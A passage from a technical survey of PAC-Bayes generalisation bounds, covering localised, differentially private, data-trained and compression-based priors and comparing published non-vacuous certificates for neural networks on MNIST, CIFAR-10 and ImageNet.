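| 60,000 | 0.0131 | 0.0061 | 0.0114 |

With 500 examples, localisation doesn't help. With 6,000, the corollary still gives a worse limit than the flat prior because its constants are larger. From 6,000 to 60,000 examples, the localised limits fall by a factor of about ten, while the flat prior's limit falls by a factor of less than seven.

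Catoni works through a case with 1000 training examples, a lowest training error of 0.2, d = 10 and δ = 0.01. The full localised theorem gives a bound of 0.332, its linear version 0.372 and the corollary 0.475 at β = 100. The 2007 bound with a flat prior gives 0.355 at its best λ, so only the full theorem improves on it.

Catoni warns in the introduction that the most elaborate results are generally better only asymptotically, and that their looser constants make them less precise on small samples. A sample is small when it has few examples relative to the number of parameters. Catoni expects people who work with images, speech or DNA to have small samples often, and advises them to try the simplest bounds first.

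Localisation helps when low training errors occur only in a small part of the parameter space, but a single localised prior over several models of different sizes reintroduces the logarithm. Catoni therefore localises within each model and chooses between models with a separate prior μ, which adds 2·log(1/μ(m)) to B for model m. For a neural network, B is also hard to compute, since it requires samples from Gibbs posteriors even when ρ is itself a Gibbs posterior.

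Alquier writes that researchers missed the technique and later rediscovered it as "mutual information bounds". In 2013, Guy Lever and colleagues derived a related bound from the prior proportional to π·exp(−λR), with the same λ as in the Gibbs posterior. Dziugaite and Roy compared this bound with networks trained at different temperatures. The bound's penalty does not depend on the data and contains the term λ²/(2n²), which reaches 0.5 at λ = n. Catoni's B uses the observed KL(ρ‖π_r) and the observed training errors, so it can be small on easy data.

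### Private priors

The third method chooses the prior by a random procedure that depends only slightly on any single example, so the prior reflects the distribution behind the data more than the particular sample. The procedure must be differentially private, a condition computer scientists developed to protect personal data. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one example can't raise the probability of any set of outcomes by more than a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.051 for ε = 0.05.

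In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, Dziugaite and Roy prove a Seeger-Maurer bound for an ε-private prior π_S built from all n examples. With probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors simultaneously,

kl(q‖p) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π_S) + log(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε·√(log(4/δ)/(2n)),

where q is the average training error and p the average risk under ρ.

The proof uses max-information. If the max-information between the sample and the prior is at most k, up to a small probability β′, then the probability of any event is at most e^k times what it would be if the prior were independent of the sample, plus β′. Here the event is that the bound fails. Setting β′ to δ/2 and running the ordinary bound with the smaller failure probability e^(−k)·δ/2 keeps the total at δ and adds k + log 2 to the KL term. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that ε-privacy limits k to nε²/2 + ε·√(n·log(2/β′)/2),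 and dividing this by n gives the two correction terms.

Later work has reduced the term that privacy adds to the bound. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) uses a form of the theorem in which privacy adds 2ε² to the upper bound on kl(q‖p). In the 2018 form, the leading term is ε²/2. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, reduce it to ε²/8 and show that their version also covers weaker kinds of privacy. The table gives k, the amount added to the KL term, for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05.

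| ε | k from the 2018 bound | k from Lampert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 93 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 336 | 108 |
| 0.2 | 1,273 | 367 |
| 1 | 30,363 | 7,833 |

At ε = 1, the older bound would be 40% and the newer one 12%, even for a posterior with no training errors and a KL term of zero. Dziugaite and Roy find that the best ε is often much less than one. A smaller ε lowers the correction but makes the prior less informative, which raises the KL term.

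Privacy adds a fixed amount to the KL term, while splitting the sample in half doubles K/n. In the earlier example, with a training error of 0.01 and a KL term of 500 under a data-free prior, the Seeger-Maurer limit was 0.0289. Suppose a better prior lowers the KL term to 100. The limit is then 0.0210 if the prior came from half of the data, and 0.0186 with the newer correction if it came from a private procedure with ε = 0.05. The private prior gives the lower limit only because the KL term is the same in both cases. In practice, a private procedure has to restrict each example's influence, so it will usually find a worse centre than ordinary training on half of the data.

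One private procedure draws a single set of weights from a Gibbs posterior and centres a Gaussian prior on it. For losses between 0 and 1, a draw at inverse temperature τ is ε-private with ε = 2τ/n. With n = 60,000 and ε = 0.05, τ is 1,500. Doubling τ gives a better-trained centre but quadruples the leading part of the correction.

Exact draws are infeasible for neural networks, and an approximate draw, for example from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, may not be strictly private. Dziugaite and Roy avoid this problem for Gaussian priors with a fixed variance. The KL term depends on the centre only through its squared distance from the trained weights, so a small shift in the centre changes the bound little. The centre therefore only has to be provably close to a private one. The guarantee then depends on a limit on the distance between the two centres, which holds only under technical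 assumptions about the training.

Practical private training usually adds Gaussian noise, which never satisfies ε-privacy exactly, only a weaker condition that allows an exception with a small probability η. Lampert and colleagues prove that the max-information still has a finite bound if nη is at most β′, but that privacy alone gives no bound if η is larger. With n = 60,000 and β′ = 0.025, η must therefore be at most about 4×10⁻⁷.

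For some algorithms the penalty can be smaller. If changing one example moves the trained weights by at most a distance D, as one can prove for regularised logistic regression, then adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 100·D to each weight gives a private centre with k of about 15, again for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. This value of k does not depend on the number of weights.

For deep networks no useful D is known, so Lampert and colleagues use a private version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, sums the gradients and adds noise before updating the weights. Their tightest result for this method requires batches that don't overlap, and it improves when the same data are split into more, smaller batches. Priors trained this way give non-vacuous bounds for networks with up to 13 million parameters.

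All these privacy results assume independent examples from one distribution. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* points out that this assumption excludes data collected under changing rules, for example when a recommendation system uses earlier clicks to decide what to show next.

Another line of work makes the set of predictors depend on the data but leaves the prior fixed. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes bounds that hold for every weight vector that training passes through. The prior and posterior are then distributions over sets of predictors, and the user still has to choose the prior without the data. The bounds contain a term for how strongly the set depends on the sample, and nobody can compute this term for practical training methods. Tuci and colleagues (2026) replace it with a stability assumption, under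 which changing a few examples changes the losses along the training path only slightly.

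## Certificates for neural networks, and how much the prior supplies

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous certificates for networks with many more weights than training examples. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, with a variance chosen from a grid, so it contained almost no information from the data.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Ordinary training brought the training errors almost to zero. Starting from the trained weights, they ran gradient descent on a square-root bound to find a Gaussian posterior with a separate variance for each weight. The final certificates come from an early version of the Seeger-Maurer bound and hold with probability 0.965.

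| Hidden layers | Weights | Posterior's training error | Posterior's test error | KL term | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 neurons | 471,000 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 3 of 600 neurons | 1,193,000 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 2 of 1,200 neurons | 2,384,000 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 1 of 600 neurons, random labels | 472,000 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | vacuous |

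In the smallest of these networks, the KL term averages 0.011 per weight, so most weights kept a mean and variance close to the prior's. With random labels the KL term is 39 times larger, because fitting noise constrains far more of the weights.

The certificates are still five to six times the test errors, whereas a test-set bound gives about 0.03. The noise also roughly doubles the networks' test errors, which were between 0.013 and 0.018 before it was added.

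### Priors trained on half of the data

Splitting the sample gave much lower certificates. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained a network on half of the 60,000 MNIST images, centred a Gaussian prior on its weights, and computed the certificate from the other half with the Seeger-Maurer bound. They also ran the method with the prior centred on randomly initialised weights. The task was now to classify all ten digits. The table gives the best certificate for each prior.

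| Network | Prior's centre | Centre's test error | Posterior's test error | KL/n | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | random | 0.879 | 0.092 | 0.1383 | 0.3155 |
| Fully connected | trained on half | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.0010 | 0.0279 |
| Convolutional | random | 0.948 | 0.051 | 0.1039 | 0.2165 |
| Convolutional | trained on half | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0001 | 0.0155 |

Earlier data-dependent priors gave much worse certificates. With the private priors that Dziugaite and Roy proposed in 2018, the same fully connected network had a certificate of 0.21 at a test error of 0.12, and 0.65 at a test error of 0.06.

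With a random centre, nearly all the learning happens in the posterior. The convolutional network's error falls from 95% to 5%, and the bound's KL term penalizes the whole change. With a trained centre, the posterior has the same test error as the centre to four decimal places, and the KL term for the convolutional network is about 3. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.05, one of the values in these experiments, a KL term of 3 means the entire weight vector can move at most 0.12.

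Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of 9, 13 and 15 layers, training the prior on 50% or 70% of the 50,000 images. The best certificate was 0.1667, for the 15-layer network with about 13 million weights and a prior trained on 70% of the images. The prior's centre had a test error of 0.1490 and the posterior had 0.1475, with a KL term of about 5.

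Some posteriors did learn from the remaining images. With the 9-layer network and a prior trained on half the images, one training objective lowered the test error from 0.2518 to 0.2307. The KL term was about 1,500 and the certificate was 0.373, compared with a certificate of 0.290 for an objective that left the posterior near the prior. On MNIST, when the KL term had less weight in training, the convolutional network's test error also fell, from 0.0104 to 0.0101, but its certificate rose from 0.0155 to 0.0296.

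### A test-set bound on the prior's centre

When the prior is learned from part of the data, the n remaining examples can also be used to compute a test-set bound for the prior's centre. If the centre has error q on these examples and true error p, the kl form of Hoeffding's inequality gives kl(q‖p) ≤ log(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, with no KL term between posterior and prior. A PAC-Bayes certificate for a posterior trained further on the same n examples should at least give a smaller upper bound on the error than this one.

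Picard-Weibel and colleagues made the comparison for fourteen published certificates, eight from the experiments above and six from a companion paper by Pérez-Ortiz and others, which covers five smaller data sets and MNIST. The test-set bound on the centre was tighter in thirteen of the fourteen.

| Data and network | Examples kept | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound on the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
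| Spambase | 1,840 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Har | 4,119 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| Mammography | 4,473 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| MNIST, companion paper | 30,000 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, prior from 50% | 25,000 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
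| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, prior from 70% | 15,000 | 0.238 | 0.226 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, prior from 50% | 25,000 | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, prior from 70% | 15,000 | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 50% | 25,000 | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior from 70% | 15,000 | 0.167 | 0.157 |

The CIFAR-10 rows correct two mistakes. Picard-Weibel and colleagues assumed 30,000 and 18,000 kept examples, but the original experiments kept 25,000 and 15,000. They also swapped two digits in one error rate. The corrections raise their test-set bounds by at most 0.0016 and don't change the ranking.

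A more important shortcut is that, for at least the last eight rows, the bound uses the centre's published error on the separate test set, which can differ from its error on the kept examples. The posterior's error on the kept examples is a reasonable stand-in, since the posterior hardly moved. Using it instead raises the test-set bound for the convolutional MNIST network from 0.0120 to 0.0145, still below 0.0155, and the other seven cases also keep their order. The Mammography result is less secure, because an error rate of 1.5% measured on 4,473 examples typically varies by 0.2 percentage points, about the size of the gap.

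The 15-layer network with a prior from 70% of the data shows why the test-set bound is hard to beat. The test-set bound's K is log(1/δ), or 3.4, while the Seeger-Maurer bound's K also includes the KL term and log(2√n), for a total of about 14. To make up for this, the posterior would need an error of about 0.141, compared with the centre's 0.149, without any increase in the KL term. The posterior's test error was 0.1475.

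Electricity is the exception, because its centre had a test error of 0.221 and a certificate of 0.223 allows for almost no penalty above that. Even with a KL term of zero, the error on the 18,124 kept examples must have been 0.215 or less. Either the posterior had learned something useful from those examples or they were easier than the test set.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that certificates of this kind show that a network generalises but don't explain why, since the centre must already predict well on new data. They add that the small prior variance needed for a tight certificate practically forces the posterior to match the prior. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, had already reached this view of data-trained priors. When they let their method choose how far to move from a trained prior, the KL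 term fell almost to zero, and the certificate became a variant of Hoeffding's bound on a validation set. García-Pérez and colleagues leave such priors out of their 2025 experiments because they regard these priors, on CIFAR-10, as a train-test split with extra machinery.

### Training on every example, and certifying every posterior

One argument for these certificates is that they use data efficiently. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues aim for "self-certified learning", which uses the whole data set both to train the predictor and to certify it.

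This advantage is small on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because holding out a few thousand examples reduces accuracy only slightly. The same paper reports results for ordinary networks trained on about 95% of the data, with the rest used for tuning. The 15-layer CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 0.1413, better than the 0.1475 of the certified posterior. If another 2,500 examples, kept out of both training and tuning, gave the same error rate, the test-set bound would be 0.160, compared with the PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.1667. For the convolutional MNIST network with 2,400 such examples, the bound would be 0.0152, about the same as the certificate of 0.0155.

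With a data-free prior, every example is used both to train the posterior and to certify it, but on MNIST this gave a higher error and a much looser bound than holding out data. The convolutional posterior had a test error of 0.051 and a certificate of 0.2165, while a network trained on half of the images had an error of 0.0104 and a test-set bound of 0.0120. The test-set bound was also better on Bioresponse and Spambase, the two smallest datasets in the comparison, where data efficiency should matter most because labelled examples are scarce.

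The second advantage is that a PAC-Bayes bound covers all posteriors at once. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used such a bound to choose training settings. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, networks with lower certificates also tended to have lower test errors. Some settings changed the prior itself, which calls for a union bound, but even 42 million combinations would add only 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the Seeger-Maurer bound.

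A test-set bound can also cover a list of finished networks with the same logarithmic penalty, so choosing among 600 runs doesn't require PAC-Bayes. Only PAC-Bayes allows gradient descent on the kept examples, where there are too many candidates to list. Such training helps when the prior is poor. In a further MNIST experiment, posterior training greatly improved a network whose prior had been trained for only one or two passes over its share of the data, but it added little when the prior was well trained.

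### Priors that favour compressible networks

A prior can also be informative without using any labels, if it gives more weight to networks that fit into a short file. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) trained networks in the ordinary way, compressed them with standard tools, and turned the compressed size into a prior weight for a version of Catoni's 2007 bound. Their certified error bounds were 46% for MNIST and 96.5% for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time.

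Lotfi and colleagues made the files much smaller. They fix a network's random initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix P before training, and then allow only weights of the form

θ = θ₀ + P·w,

where w has far fewer entries than θ. Training adjusts w and rounds each entry to one of L shared values, which are also learned. The file needs only w and the list of values, since the receiver can rebuild θ₀ and P. If w has d entries and H is the average number of bits an efficient code needs for each entry, the length is at most about

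d·H + L·(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits.

If the prior is built from this code and the posterior puts all its mass on the one compressed network, the KL term is at most l·log 2 + 2·log l for a file of l bits. With d = 1,000, H = 2 and L = 7, the file has 2,184 bits and the KL term is about 1,530. If the network made no errors on 60,000 training examples, Catoni's 2007 bound on its error rate would be 2.5%. The user may tune d and L on the data if the file also records the chosen settings, which takes only a few bits.

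The table gives their certificates for three kinds of prior.

| Data set | Data-free prior | Prior from another data set | Prior from part of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | not tested | 40.9% |

The middle column replaces θ₀ with weights trained on a different image dataset, such as ImageNet when the task is CIFAR-10. The certificate then covers only the adaptation to the new task. The last column has the problem described above. Lotfi and colleagues therefore base their explanation on the first column.

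They argue that a certificate with a data-free prior limits everything the network has learned. The certificate is linked to compression. Suppose two people have the MNIST training images and one wants to send the other the labels. Sending the labels directly takes about 199,000 bits. Sending the compressed network takes about 3,100 bits, and a list of corrections for its error rate of about 4% takes another 22,000, so the message shrinks to about an eighth of the size. If the labels were random, no code could shorten the message on average. With a prior trained on half of the data, the receiver would also need the network that defines the prior, and the KL term doesn't include that network's size.

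Several experiments support the argument. Among networks of 500,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10, convolutional networks were more compressible than fully connected ones, which matches their better test accuracy. Shuffling the pixels of the images made the convolutional networks less compressible than the fully connected ones. When the labels were shuffled, every certificate was 100%. Gradient descent on the full data set gave nearly the same certificates as stochastic gradient descent, 11.2% and 11.55% on MNIST, so the randomness of stochastic training doesn't seem necessary for these guarantees.

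### What compression leaves unexplained

Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that these certificates are valid and that the prior is data-free. They argue, however, that the explanation comes from the idea that compressible networks generalise, which enters through the prior. They would prefer to build such ideas directly into the training objective.

They are right that the idea doesn't come from the theorem. But a compression certificate, unlike a test-set bound, shows that a short list of networks, drawn up before anyone saw the labels, contains one that fits the labels reasonably well. That is a specific reason to expect low risk, though it doesn't explain why real photographs have compressible solutions or why training finds them.

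Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, raise a different objection, based on the two terms of the bound. In their experiments with the method, the compressed network's training error was large, and it rose towards the test error as n grew. The published file sizes also suggest large training errors. The best MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues is 0.38 KB, which gives a KL term of about 2,200 and would certify an error of 3.6% if the network made no training errors. The actual certificate of 11.6% implies an error of about 4% on the training images. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and a 46.3 KB file, the same calculation implies that the compressed network misclassifies nearly three quarters of its training images.

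That is far from what Zhou and colleagues had hoped for. They calculated that if a network stored in a 30 KB file kept a training accuracy of 90% and a test accuracy of 70%, Catoni's 2007 bound would be about 32%, close to the true error of 30%. The file is now within a factor of two of that size, but most of the accuracy is gone.

The certificate therefore covers a much worse predictor than the network people would use. Lotfi and colleagues list this as an open problem. The original network's risk is at most the compressed network's risk plus the probability that the two networks disagree. A user could estimate that probability from fresh unlabelled inputs, but the resulting bound would be no lower than the compressed network's certificate. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) studies unmodified trained networks.

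Zhang and Louis also find that the KL term stays almost flat as the number of examples grows, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that it does not capture how the difficulty of learning changes with more data. The term stays flat partly because the file length depends mainly on d, so it can change little when d is fixed. Lotfi and colleagues choose d to minimise the bound, so their KL term can adapt to the task. They also report that their certificates are better for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice, and this limitation is harder to address.

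### Data-free certificates up to 2025

The table compares the best certificates from priors that used none of the images in the bound or any other image set.

| Work | Prior | Bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | compressed size | Catoni 2007 | 46% | 100% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020 | Gaussian, random centre | Seeger-Maurer | 21.7% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | compressed size | Catoni 2007 | 11.6% | 58.2% |
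| García-Pérez and colleagues, 2025 | Gaussian, random centre | Seeger-Maurer | 31.5% | 73.8% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for the 2020 method comes from a run by Lotfi and colleagues, and it is no better than guessing. The 73.8% certificate from García-Pérez and colleagues is a large improvement for Gaussian priors. However, the 58.2% compression certificate is tighter and three years older, so theirs is not the first non-vacuous certificate on CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior, although they present it as the first.

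García-Pérez and colleagues' 31.5% certificate on MNIST is for a fully connected network with 600 neurons per hidden layer and a prior with a random centre. The same type of network, also with a random centre, had a certificate of 31.55% in 2020, so better formulas and training objectives have made little difference when the prior stays the same. García-Pérez and colleagues think PAC-Bayes in its current form is unlikely to explain why deep learning works.

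### A prior over functions

Weight-space priors may not explain how well neural networks generalize. Zhang and Louis tested one of the best-regarded PAC-Bayes measures of this kind on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. With the same training settings, the measure was nearly identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed widely.

They contrast it with Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound, which depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. That probability is the prior weight π(A) from the earlier calculation, where A contains every network without training errors, however far apart their weights are. The bound was non-vacuous, ranked the three data sets correctly and tracked how their errors fell with more examples.

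This result suggests that, at the depth of ResNet-50, random weights still give enough probability to useful functions on these tasks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues claim that deep networks have no natural prior that favours good predictors, but their argument concerns very wide networks whose depth grows without limit.

Zhang and Louis discuss the limits of their evidence. They used two-class versions of the data sets and approximated the probability with a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network. The approximation leaves out the optimiser and any features a finite network learns during training. The guarantee also concerns a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, and this function need not behave like the trained network.
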